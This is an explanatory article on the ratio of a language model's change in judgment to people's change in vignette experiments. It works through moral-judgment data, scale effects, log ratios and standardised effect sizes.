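# Comparing the size of experimental effects in language models and in people: ratios of change as a measure of alignment

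## Factors, judgments and effects: the experiment behind the measure

The ratio of changes measures how closely a large language model's reactions resemble people's. Researchers alter one feature of a short story, such as how much is at stake, and record how much the average judgment changes among people and in the model's answers. The ratio is the model's change divided by the human change. Researchers who make such comparisons often use "alignment" narrowly, to mean agreement between a model's judgments and those of a particular group of people, whether or not those people judge well.

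The two changes being compared come from a vignette or scenario experiment, a method psychologists used before language models existed. *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) describes the method: participants read carefully constructed, realistic scenarios and report a judgment, an attitude or an intention, while the researcher controls what differs between scenarios. A factor is a feature that the researcher changes on purpose, and a condition is a version of the story with every factor set to a given value. For example, a story about a doctor's waiting room, with mild symptoms in one version and severe symptoms in another, has one factor (the stakes) and two conditions.

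In the simplest design, each participant reads one randomly assigned version of the story. People differ in ways unrelated to the story, such as how strict they are about rules or how readily they give high ratings. Random assignment spreads these differences across the conditions, so a gap between the group averages that is larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the factor. The alternative is to show every participant all the versions, which removes differences between people from the comparison but also lets participants see what is changing. Aguinis and Bradley point out that participants who read only one version have nothing to compare it to and may give poorly anchored ratings, so the story needs plenty of context.

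They also note that people may respond differently to a hypothetical story than to the real event, especially when the decision is momentous. This matters less for comparing people with a language model than for predicting what people will do, since the model also has only the text to go on. A harder problem is changing one detail without changing anything else. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a product that costs $8 in one condition and $5 in the other. A model may infer from the higher price that competitors' prices and the wider economy have changed too. People also draw inferences from a changed detail, but not necessarily the same ones. When the inferences differ, people and the model are responding to somewhat different changes.

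### Levels, changes and their uncertainty

Suppose four people read the low-stakes version of a story and rate an action 5, 6, 6 and 7 on a scale from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). Four others read the high-stakes version and answer 3, 4, 4 and 5. A level is the average judgment in a single condition, so the levels here are 6 and 4. The change is the difference between two levels. Subtracting the low-stakes level from the high-stakes level gives a human change (D_H) of 4 − 6 = −2. The opposite order would also work, but the order must be the same for people and models because the sign shows whether ratings rose or fell. A model whose ratings average 3 at low stakes and 1 at high stakes also has a model change (D_M) of −2, although its average ratings are three points lower than people's in both conditions.

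Another four people would have given somewhat different ratings. The standard error expresses how much this matters: it is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for tests of language models, and they are the ordinary ones of statistics. For an average,

standard error = standard deviation / √n,

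where the standard deviation describes the spread of the individual answers and n is their number. With 100 answers and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

For a change between two separate groups, the squared standard errors add:

standard error of the change = √(SE_low² + SE_high²).

If both groups have a standard error of 0.15, the change between them has a standard error of about 0.21. A change is therefore less certain than either of its levels, unless one group's answers do not vary at all, and it is usually a smaller number too. These two properties cause much of the trouble with dividing one change by another.

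The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For a change of −1.0 with a standard error of 0.21, that gives roughly −1.4 to −0.6. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true change. The multiplier 1.96 assumes a fairly large sample, and with four answers per group it would make the interval too narrow.

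### How a language model takes the test

A language model produces its answer in small pieces of text, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks among them. At temperature 1, it draws each token with the probability the model assigned. Lower settings favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. At temperature 1, the same question can get a 4 one time and a 6 the next, so researchers ask it many times, each time in a fresh session, and average the answers.

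*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a practical guide to collecting ratings of words, lists three ways to get a rating from a model: one run at temperature 0, a run at temperature 0 that also records the token probabilities, and repeated runs at a higher temperature, summarised by their mean and spread. Using token probabilities removes the noise of sampling. If a model gives probability 0.2 to the answer "4", 0.5 to "5" and 0.3 to "6", its expected rating is 5.1, and a single run is enough to calculate it. But the method needs a model that answers without reasoning in text first and a provider that discloses the probabilities.

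Temperature 0 can be a bad choice for measuring changes. Suppose a model chooses to break a rule with probability 0.6 in one condition and 0.9 in the other. Sampling at temperature 1 will detect the change of 0.3, but at temperature 0 the model breaks the rule every time in both conditions, so no change appears. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, temperature 0 inflates a change of 0.1 into a change of 1. Similarly, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because this can bias the average and make scores differ more from question to question. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Lin lists rounding in the computation, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced model updates as remaining sources of variation.

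Researchers can no longer choose the temperature for some recent models. According to the supplement to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), two OpenAI reasoning models, gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2, accept only their default temperature of 1.0. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many companies' models.

Repeating one prompt shows how much a model's answers vary for that prompt, but not how much they depend on its wording. Wording can have a large effect. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg in which moral judgments changed sharply when the label "Case 1" was replaced with "(A)". The standard remedy comes from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, who asked models to choose between two actions. They wrote each question in three forms and presented the actions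 in both orders, then sampled answers to each of the six versions and averaged over all of them. This gives a choice probability, which is how often the model picks a given action when the form of the question is chosen at random.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used this procedure to measure how a model's judgments change when a scenario is altered, with ten repetitions per version, or 60 answers per scenario. In one scenario, a gang holds a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. In the altered scenario, the hostages are "your family". The change is the probability of breaking the rule in the altered scenario minus the probability in the original. For people, it is the difference between the shares who favored breaking the rule in each scenario, which Sauter and Schirmer took from a survey of 132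 participants who each saw one version of a scenario. Making the person in need a relative or friend raised the human share by about 12 percentage points on average.

Sauter and Schirmer entered a probability of 0.5 when a model gave no valid answer at all to one form of a question. This avoids gaps in the data, but a model that refuses in both conditions then shows a change of zero, the same as a model whose answers don't differ between conditions.

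The number of repetitions needed depends on how much the answers vary. Lin mentions 5 to 100 runs, or a rule fixed in advance, such as sampling until the 95% interval is no wider than ±0.2 on a five-point scale. That rule would require nearly 140 answers if the standard deviation were 1.2, and about 24 if it were 0.5. Repeated runs of a model do not count as separate participants, because they are all draws from one system. They also tend to vary less than human answers do. Their standard error measures how precisely the researcher has estimated that model's average for that prompt, and does not cover other wordings or other models.

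### The running example: two stories, two levels of stakes

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, ran a small experiment of this kind on people and on three language models. They proposed that people save mental effort by following a simple moral rule when little is at stake, and reason more laboriously when a lot is. If so, higher stakes should make following the rule seem less acceptable and breaking it more acceptable.

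The experiment used two stories. In the triage story, an urgent-care doctor faces a line of ten patients, and the rule is first come, first served. Symptoms range from low to medium severity in the low-stakes condition and from medium to high in the high-stakes condition. Both conditions have the same waiting times and the same gap in severity between the first patient and the worst-off one, who is never first in line. In the property story, a stranger offers a man named Hank money to paint ten of his neighbours' front doors blue, and the rule is to leave other people's property alone. The offer is $50,000 at low stakes and $5 million at high stakes.

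After two comprehension questions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally acceptable it would be to follow the rule (treat the first patient first, turn the stranger away) and then how acceptable it would be to break it (treat someone else first, do as the stranger asks). They then answered an open-ended question about what should ideally happen. Each participant was randomly assigned one story and one level of stakes. Of the 220 people recruited online, 20 failed the comprehension questions, which left 50 in each of the four cells. Each person gave both ratings, so the "follow" and "break" figures within a cell are not independent.

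The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Wu and colleagues put each question to each model 50 times at temperature 1, always in the wording that the human participants read. The table gives the mean ratings, with standard deviations in parentheses. The change is the high-stakes mean minus the low-stakes mean; because the means are rounded, it can be off by up to 0.1. The last column shows the share of queries, across both conditions, that passed the comprehension check and produced a number.

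| Story | Rating | Subject | Low stakes | High stakes | Change | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Follow the rule | People | 5.6 (1.5) | 4.0 (1.9) | −1.6 | 100% |
| | | GPT-4 | 7.0 (0) | 6.5 (1.1) | −0.5 | 100% |
| | | GPT-3.5 | 5.1 (1.4) | 5.0 (1.4) | −0.1 | 33% |
| | | Mixtral | 2.0 (0.2) | 2.1 (0.6) | +0.1 | 100% |
| Triage | Break the rule | People | 4.2 (1.6) | 5.4 (1.6) | +1.2 | 100% |
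| | | GPT-4 | 3.4 (1.2) | 4.8 (1.2) | +1.4 | 94% |
| | | GPT-3.5 | 5.4 (1.3) | 6.0 (0) | +0.6 | 21% |
| | | Mixtral | 6.5 (0.8) | 6.3 (1.0) | −0.2 | 100% |
| Property | Follow the rule | People | 6.4 (1.4) | 5.9 (1.5) | −0.5 | 100% |
| | | GPT-4 | 7.0 (0) | 7.0 (0) | 0.0 | 100% |
| | | GPT-3.5 | 5.8 (1.2) | 5.4 (1.5) | −0.4 | 75% |
| | | Mixtral | 5.0 (0.4) | 5.0 (0.2) | 0.0 | 100% |
| Property | Break the rule | People | 4.4 (1.7) | 5.3 (1.5) | +0.9 | 100% |
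| | | GPT-4 | 3.3 (0.5) | 3.8 (0.4) | +0.5 | 98% |
| | | GPT-3.5 | 4.9 (1.2) | 5.3 (1.5) | +0.4 | 75% |
| | | Mixtral | 3.5 (0.8) | 5.1 (0.2) | +1.6 | 100% |

All three models date from 2023, and newer systems have since overtaken them. The numbers are still useful for learning the method, but they are poor evidence about any model in use today.

All four average human ratings moved in the predicted direction, but some of the changes are less certain than others. For following the triage rule, the two means have standard errors of 1.5/√50 = 0.21 and 1.9/√50 = 0.27, so the change of −1.6 has a standard error of 0.34 and a 95% interval from about −2.3 to −0.9. For following the property rule, the same calculation gives the change of −0.5 an interval from about −1.1 to +0.1, so the true human change could be zero.

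The models' rows need to be read with caution. At low stakes, GPT-4 rated following the rule at exactly 7 in every run of both stories. The formula therefore gives a standard error of zero, though a different wording might well have produced a 6. Because 7 is also the top of the scale, the rating could only move down. GPT-3.5 often failed the comprehension questions or declined to give a number, so some of its means rest on very few answers. For GPT-3.5's ratings of following the triage rule, Wu and colleagues report a test with 1.3 degrees of freedom, a quantity that depends on the number of answers in each condition. A value that low is possible only if one condition had just two usable answers. It must be the high-stakes condition, where the mean was 5.0, because two whole-number ratings can't average 5.1, the low-stakes mean.

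## The ratio of changes: definition and reading

A model can come close to people's average judgments in every condition and still miss how those judgments change between conditions. Suppose people rate an action 5.0 at low stakes and 5.4 at high stakes, while a model rates it 5.2 both times. The model is only 0.2 points off each time, but its rating does not change with the stakes. A model that answers 3.0 and 3.4 is 2.0 points off each time but reproduces the human change of 0.4. The error in a model's change equals its error at high stakes minus its error at low stakes, so an error that is the same in both conditions cancels out, while errors in opposite directions add up.

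This happens with real data too. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, studied language models as simulated participants in social-science experiments. They asked whether realistic simulated answers, meaning ones that reproduce the properties of human answers, also give accurate estimates of an intervention's effect. Realism and accuracy were weakly correlated, and choosing models or prompts for their realism could make the estimates less accurate. The pattern held in two further experiments, which spanned 12 and 27 countries and had 20,785 participants.

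Sauter and Schirmer made a similar comparison for moral judgments. Their data set, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 dilemmas and up to three altered versions of each. The relational version makes the person in need a relative or friend, the consequentialist version spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, and the emotional version describes the victims' suffering. In the hostage dilemma, the consequentialist version adds that killing the gang's leader could prevent further deaths and crimes, and the emotional version adds that the hostages can be heard screaming on a recording. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on these dilemmas and surveyed people about 20 of the dilemmas.

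All three contexts increased the share of people who favoured breaking the rule, by 0.122 in the relational context (95% interval 0.05 to 0.19), 0.105 in the emotional one (0.04 to 0.18) and 0.083 in the consequentialist one (0.04 to 0.13). Nearly all the models moved in the same direction, typically by 0.05 to 0.15. For most models, the largest change came in the consequentialist context, where the average human change was smallest. However, the intervals for people overlap so much that the order of the three effects could be due to chance.

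Sauter and Schirmer then checked whether the models that agree with people about the original dilemmas also change their judgments as people do. For the originals, they sorted each judgment into "break the rule", "follow the rule" or "ambiguous" and counted how often a model's judgment fell in the same class as the human majority's. For the shifts, they ranked the scenarios by how much they moved people and by how much they moved the model, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match and around 0 if they are unrelated. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both agreed with people on 45% of the originals, but GPT-5.1's correlations for the three contexts were 0.06, 0.11 and 0.03, compared with 0.24, 0.37 and 0.39 for Qwen3-8B. OpenHermes-2.5, another small model, agreed with people on 35% of the originals but had the highest correlation of all the models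 in the emotional context, 0.61.

They conclude that agreement in the base case does not imply agreement in the shifts. That is right for individual models, but the two are related. Across the 22 models, base agreement has a correlation of about 0.6 with the average of each model's three correlations. The human data are also noisy for single scenarios. Only about 33 of the 132 participants judged each version, so the human shift in one scenario has a standard error of roughly 0.12, which is as large as the average shift. Noise of this size pulls every correlation towards zero, so a low value is weak evidence that a model reacts to the wrong scenarios.

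A rank correlation also ignores size, so measuring how large a model's shifts are takes a different calculation. If the shifts were all a tenth as large as people's but in the same order, the correlation would still be 1.

### Definition and readings

The ratio of changes is

R = D_M / D_H,

where D_M is the model's change and D_H is the human change. Multiplying the human change by R gives the model's change. Reversing the order of subtraction for both changes leaves R as it was, but reversing it for only one turns agreement into apparent opposition. R has no value when the human change is exactly zero, and it becomes unreliable when the human change is close to zero compared with its standard error.

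The table shows how to read R, using the human change of −1.6 for following the rule in the triage story.

| R | Model's change | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.8 | The model moved the opposite way, half as far as people |
| 0 | 0 | The model did not move |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | The model moved the same way, half as far (under-reaction) |
| 1 | −1.6 | The model moved as far as people |
| 2 | −3.2 | The model moved the same way, twice as far (over-reaction) |

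The two changes must also come from the same scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer give an average consequentialist shift of 0.175 for Qwen3-8B, and the human average is 0.083. The model's average appears to come from the full data set, while the human average comes from 20 scenarios. Their ratio, 2.1, would therefore mix the difference between the model and people with a difference between sets of scenarios.

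Both under-reaction and over-reaction are common. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which compares language models with people in experiments on business decisions, estimates how strongly forecasts react to new data in a forecasting task. In a stable environment, this coefficient was 0.164 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for people, a ratio of 0.28. In an unstable one, it was 0.331 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for people, a ratio of 0.37. All four models listed for this task reacted less than people in both environments, with ratios between 0.26 and 0.80. These coefficients are slopes rather than differences between two conditions, but dividing them works the same way.

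*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises evidence in the other direction. In large replication projects by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the published main effects across dozens of psychological experiments. But the models' effects were often larger than the human ones, and some were significant where the original study had found no significant effect. Such projects usually calculate effect sizes by dividing each change by the spread of the answers, which can itself make a model's reaction look bigger.

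"Under" and "over" here mean relative to people, who are not always right. Across the single-participant experiments in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, the models' decisions were on average more rational than the human ones. A model that reacts less than people do to random fluctuations may well forecast better than they do. R measures resemblance to people, so a model with a ratio of 0.28 can be a poor simulation of human forecasters and still be useful to someone who wants accurate forecasts.

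A ratio of 0 also has several possible causes. The model may have ignored the factor, or its answers may have been stuck at one end of the scale. Sampling at temperature 0 may have hidden a change in its probabilities, or the researcher may have recorded refusals in both conditions as 0.5. Researchers can usually tell which happened from the individual answers, but not from R.

### What happens when the scale changes

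Researchers can convert ratings from a 1–7 scale to a 0–100 scale by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 100/6. The human change in the triage story becomes −26.7 instead of −1.6, and GPT-4's becomes −8.3 instead of −0.5. R is 0.31 on both scales. In general, if every rating y becomes a + b·y, taking the difference between two averages removes a, and dividing one change by the other removes b.

The cancellation fails when people and the model answer on different scales. If the conversion multiplies the model's answers by b_M and people's answers by b_H, the new ratio is

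(b_M / b_H) × R.

A model that reacts exactly like people, but answers on a scale from 0 to 100 while they answer on one from 1 to 7, has a ratio of changes of 16.7 instead of 1. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, show a milder case with simulated data. The true human effect was 0.30 and the uncorrected model estimate averaged about 0.75, a ratio of 2.5. They attribute this difference to the different scales of the two outcomes.

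Giving people and the model the same printed scale helps, but they may still use it differently. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, point out that one model may use all five values of a five-point scale while another effectively uses three. A model that squeezes its ratings into the middle of the scale gets a low R even if it registers every difference that people do. Comparing the ratios for several factors gives a hint about the cause. A compressed scale is a plausible explanation if a model's ratios are all close to 0.5, but not if they are 0.1 for one factor and 1.2 for another.

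Probabilities raise a further problem because changes in them are commonly expressed in two ways. Suppose the share of people who would break a rule rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and a model's probability of breaking it rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The changes are 0.10 and 0.05, so R is 0.5. Many statistical models instead use log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale the human change is 0.41 and the model's is 0.75, so R is 1.8. The same answers show under-reaction in percentage points and over-reaction in log odds. Both results are correct, because the model's probability rose by fewer points than the human share but doubled.

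Converting probabilities to log odds is not a transformation of the form a + by, so R can differ between the two scales. A paper therefore has to state which scale it used, and anyone computing R from published figures has to take both changes from the same scale. For example, Sauter and Schirmer report the human effect for the relational context as 0.122 in probability and 0.678 in log odds.

### The asymmetry around 1

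The ratio is between 0 and 1 when a model under-reacts in the right direction, but it has no upper limit when a model over-reacts. A model that moves half as far as people has a ratio of 0.5, which is 0.5 below 1, while a model that moves twice as far has a ratio of 2, which is 1 above it. The average of the two ratios is 1.25, which suggests over-reaction even though the models are off by the same factor of two in opposite directions.

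Taking the logarithm of R removes this asymmetry. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69 and that of 2 is +0.69, so the two average to 0, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. Swapping the human and model changes in the ratio only reverses the sign. The log ratio is useful for measuring by what factor a model's reactions are too strong or too weak, provided that people and the model always moved in the same direction and no change is close to zero. The forecasting coefficients meet these conditions.

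Many data sets include ratios that are zero or negative, which have no logarithm. Dropping them removes the cases in which the model failed to react or moved the wrong way, so the model looks closer to people than it is. Ratios just above 0 also cause problems. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6, so a model that changed a hundredth as much as people counts as being as far from them as one that changed a hundred times as much.

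For some purposes the asymmetry is right. The definition of R implies that

D_M − D_H = (R − 1) × D_H,

so the distance between R and 1 is the model's error as a fraction of the human change. At R = 0.5 the model misses by half the human change, and at R = 2 it misses by all of it. It also misses by all of it at R = 0. Someone who wants to predict human ratings and cares how many points the prediction is off should keep the plain ratio. How to average such ratios over several factors is a separate matter.

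### The ratios for the two stories

The table below shows the changes that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-4 and Mixtral, divided by the human changes. It leaves out GPT-3.5 because that model gave so few usable answers. The published means have only one decimal place, so the parentheses show how far rounding could move each ratio. They do not include the much larger uncertainty from sampling.

| Story | Rating | Human change | GPT-4's change | GPT-4's R | Mixtral's change | Mixtral's R |
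|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Follow the rule | −1.6 | −0.5 | 0.31 (0.26 to 0.37) | +0.1 | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0) |
| Triage | Break the rule | +1.2 | +1.4 | 1.17 (1.00 to 1.36) | −0.2 | −0.17 (−0.27 to −0.08) |
| Property | Follow the rule | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Property | Break the rule | +0.9 | +0.5 | 0.56 (0.40 to 0.75) | +1.6 | 1.78 (1.50 to 2.13) |

GPT-4's ratios run from 0 to 1.17, so no single number describes its sensitivity to stakes. Even within the triage story, more severe symptoms moved its rating of following the rule about a third as far as people's, and its rating of breaking the rule slightly further than people's. The scale may explain part of this difference. At low stakes, GPT-4 always rated following the rule 7, the top of the scale. If it would have given higher ratings on a longer scale, the measured fall is too small.

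When asked the open-ended question of whom the doctor should ideally treat first, more people chose a sicker patient at high stakes than at low stakes. GPT-4 chose the first patient in line every time in both conditions, so its ratio for that question is 0, even though its ratio for rating the same departure from the queue is 1.17. A ratio of changes therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, story, factor and question. It can be close to 1 when a model rates an action, even if the model never recommends that action.

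Mixtral's two negative ratios in the triage story are better described as no reaction than as reversals, because both changes are less than one standard error from zero. Its ratio of 1.78 in the property story is a clear over-reaction. The excess came from the low-stakes condition, where Mixtral rated breaking the rule 3.5 and people rated it 4.4. At high stakes the two ratings were close, at 5.1 for Mixtral and 5.3 for people. R alone does not show which condition is responsible.

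*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) also found that a person and a language model largely agreed on rankings but not on the size of a difference. The two scored 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from a finished program, and a version that a language model had refined to make it easier to read. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.77, and both preferred the refined version in at least 18 pairs. But the model judge's gap between raw and refined code was 2.8 times the person's, almost entirely because the two disagreed about the raw code. With only one human rater, the study cannot show which of them was wrong, but a check on rankings alone would have missed the difference in the size of the gap.

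A moderate ratio also doesn't show whether the model and people reached the same verdict. For breaking the property rule, GPT-4's ratings rose from 3.3 to 3.8, a little over half the human change from 4.4 to 5.3 (R = 0.56). But GPT-4's ratings stayed on the "unacceptable" side of the midpoint, 4, while the human averages were on the "acceptable" side throughout. Printing the four ratings next to R takes one line and prevents this kind of misreading.

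### Versions of the ratio in published work

There is no standard name or formula for the ratio. Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, makes it a main measure, calls it the Effect Size Ratio and defines it with absolute values:

ESR = |D_M| / |D_H|.

The human data come from an experiment by Solt, Mühlenbernd and Burbelko in which 371 participants read short dialogues. In each dialogue, a speaker gives a precise number ("$500") or an approximate one ("about $500"), either to someone who needs precision, such as an insurance agent, or to someone who does not, such as a curious friend. The participants then rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on six traits, including competence and helpfulness. Mühlenbernd asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions, ten times each at temperature 1.

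He computed the ratio for ten effects that were statistically significant in people. Five are simple changes, such as how much more competent a precise speaker seems than an approximate one. The other five are interactions, which are differences between two changes. For example, precision raises perceived competence more when the listener is an insurance agent than when it is a friend, and D_H can be the difference between those two increases.

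Because the ratio uses absolute values, a model that moves as far as people but in the wrong direction still gets a perfect 1. Mühlenbernd therefore checked directions separately, and all three models moved the right way on every effect he tested. But their changes differed in size from people's: with the instructions that the human participants had read, the average distance of the ratio from 1 was 0.39 for GPT-4o mini, 0.54 for Claude and 1.48 for Gemini. The ratio can't fall below 0, so an average distance above 1 requires strong over-reaction.

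The ratio depended on the prompt as well as the model. When Mühlenbernd told the models to consider what the speaker might know and intend before rating, the average distance fell to 0.31 for Claude and 0.85 for Gemini, and stayed about the same for GPT-4o mini. When he instead showed them a worked example about the choice between precise and approximate wording, Gemini's average distance rose to 2.09. A low distance under one prompt may therefore not carry over to another.

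Taking absolute values did little harm in Mühlenbernd's study because the directions agreed. It does more harm in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, a person who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the original does so "to shave him" in the new version. In all, 374 people rated either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

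On the originals, each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.97 or higher, but the changes were much less alike. The table shows the mean absolute shift, the average size of the change from original to new version regardless of direction, and the ratio of each model's shift to the human shift. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on data from psychological experiments.

| Subject | Mean absolute shift | Divided by the human shift |
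|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.57 |

Schröder and colleagues call GPT-4o mini "GPT-4" in this comparison, so the 0.19 is not a result for the larger GPT-4. They also publish this model's average rating for every scenario, and in 6 of the 30 it moved in the opposite direction from people. Absolute values don't show this. Most of these shifts are tiny, but one is large. In the original scenario, someone stays to help a colleague start their car and misses the beginning of a concert; in the new version, they miss the beginning of their own wedding. The average human rating fell from 2.90 to 1.20, while the model's rose from 2.96 to 3.84. R is −0.52, but using absolute shifts treats this as if the model had moved about half as far as people in the same direction. If shifts in the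 wrong direction count as negative in all 30 scenarios, the model's average shift falls from 0.42 to 0.31, and the ratio from 0.19 to 0.14.

Noise also inflates the mean absolute change, because random errors tend to cancel out when signed changes are averaged over many scenarios, but not when absolute values are. If a true change is zero and its estimate has roughly normal errors, the absolute value of the estimate will average about 0.8 standard errors. A model that never reacted to anything would therefore show a mean absolute change of about 0.4 if each estimated change had a standard error of 0.5.

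In this study the standard errors of GPT-4o mini's changes are mostly below 0.2, so noise explains only a small part of its 0.42. The exception is a scenario in which someone gives away his coat in cold weather, which becomes warm weather in the new version. The model's average rating rose from 3.04 to 3.50, while people's fell from 3.09 to 1.41. But the model's ten ratings of the original have a standard deviation of 2.47. With an average of 3.04 and a maximum of 4, that is possible only if one rating was at or near −4 and the other nine averaged about 3.8. Without that one rating, the model's average fell slightly, from about 3.8 to 3.50, in the same direction as people's.

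Other papers express R as a percentage, the share of the human effect that the model recovers. Persson and colleagues used an archive of experiments in which the website Upworthy tested different headlines on its readers. A language model's uncorrected answers recovered 39% of the human effect, so R was 0.39. The percentage is easy to understand when R is between 0 and 1, but misleading outside that range. Mixtral's R of 1.78 would become "178% recovered", which sounds like a success even though the model's effect was 78% larger than the human one.

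Persson and colleagues closed the gap by calibration, which means using human data to learn how the model's answers translate into human ones. The simplest version multiplies the model's change by 1/R, which is about 2.6 for R = 0.39. They used a more flexible method based on the same principle, that a model can still predict people's changes well if its own are consistently 39% as large.

This assumes that the choice of headline gives no further information about the human response once the model's answer and the reader's characteristics are known. It also assumes that the relationship between model answers and human responses is the same in the new experiment as in the old one. Data on past headlines can cast doubt on these assumptions, but only new human data can confirm that they hold for a new kind of headline. When R varies as much between questions as GPT-4's does in the triage story,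 no single constant will work for all of them.

A ratio of a model's figure to a human one can also mean the opposite of what R means. Choi and colleagues study language models that grade texts and images, and they define a "discrimination breadth ratio" as the model's breadth divided by the human breadth. They use a statistical model to estimate the underlying quality of each graded item from its ratings. The breadth is the median quality of the items with the highest rating minus the median quality of those with the lowest. It measures how much quality must change for the rating to cross the whole scale, whereas R compares how much ratings change when people and the model see the same difference.

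The breadth ratio moves in the opposite direction to R. Suppose that an improvement of one unit in quality raises human ratings by one point and a model's by two. R is then 2, an over-reaction. To get from 1 to 5 on the rating scale, an item must improve by four units for people but only two for the model, so the breadth ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. Choi and colleagues therefore call a judge with a breadth ratio below 1 "hypersensitive" and one with a ratio above 1 "insensitive". They also describe a ratio above 1 as amplifying differences in quality, which suggests high sensitivity and makes the measure easy to misread.

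Nearly all the ratios Choi and colleagues report are above 1. The highest, 4.40, is for GPT-4o judging the visual quality of edited images. A reader who mistook that figure for an R would conclude that GPT-4o reacts more than four times as strongly as people, but Choi and colleagues classify it as insensitive. A paper that reports such a ratio has to state which quantity is the numerator, what changes, and what stays fixed.

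## Raw and standardised changes

The same data can show a model under-reacting or over-reacting, depending on how researchers express the two changes. In the property story from Wu and colleagues, higher stakes moved GPT-4's rating of breaking the rule by 0.5 points and people's by 0.9, a ratio of 0.56. Dividing each change by the spread of the corresponding answers, as psychologists often do, makes GPT-4's effect about twice the human one.

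### Formulas for a change

A raw change, whether in average ratings or in choice probabilities, keeps the units of the answers:

D = mean_high − mean_low, or D = p_high − p_low.

Choices also allow a change in log odds:

L = ln(p_high / (1 − p_high)) − ln(p_low / (1 − p_low)).

Unlike probabilities, log odds have no upper or lower limit. Some papers report the odds ratio, which is e raised to the power L. An odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect, so odds ratios need to be converted back to logarithms before one is divided by another. If the odds ratio is 4 for people and 1 for a model, dividing the model's by the human one gives 0.25, which suggests that the model reacts weakly. The ratio of their logarithms is 0, which correctly indicates that the model doesn't react.

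A standardised effect divides the change by the spread of the answers. The most common one is Cohen's d:

d = (mean_high − mean_low) / s, with s = √((SD_low² + SD_high²) / 2)

for groups of equal size. A d of 0.5 means that the average moved by half a standard deviation.

Studies can also express an effect as a correlation r between the condition (coded 0 or 1) and the answer. Since r cannot exceed 1, large effects bunch together near the limit. Fisher's z stretches them out again:

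z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The standard error of Fisher's z depends almost entirely on the sample size, which makes z convenient for pooling many studies. For two groups of equal size, Cohen's d converts to a correlation by r = d / √(d² + 4), and for small effects z is about half of d. Because d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, both d and z depend on the spread of the answers.

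### How the spread reverses the verdict

In the property story, the combined standard deviation of ratings of breaking the rule is 1.60 for people and 0.45 for GPT-4. The human d is 0.9 / 1.60 = 0.56, and GPT-4's is 0.5 / 0.45 = 1.10, which is 1.97 times the human d. Working back from the published t statistics gives a similar ratio of 1.9, so rounding in the published means does not explain the result. The table compares the raw and standardised ratios for all four ratings.

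| Story | Rating | People's d | GPT-4's d | Ratio of d values | Raw ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Follow the rule | −0.93 | −0.64 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Triage | Break the rule | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| Property | Follow the rule | −0.34 | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| Property | Break the rule | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.97 | 0.56 |

Standardising raised the ratio in every case where it gave a number. The reason is visible in the formula:

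d_M / d_H = R × (s_H / s_M),

where s_H and s_M are the human and model standard deviations. The ratio of d values is the raw ratio multiplied by how much more people's answers vary than the model's. In the property story that multiplier is 3.5.

A ratio of d values compares how easily the two conditions can be told apart from the model's answers and from people's. If ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen high-stakes rating would exceed a randomly chosen low-stakes one about 65% of the time for people and 78% of the time for GPT-4, even though GPT-4's average rating changed less.

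People's answers vary mostly because people disagree with one another, while a model's repeated answers to one prompt vary only through random sampling. Dividing the effect of stakes by the spread of answers therefore compares it with disagreement in people but with sampling noise in the model, so the two d values are not in the same unit.

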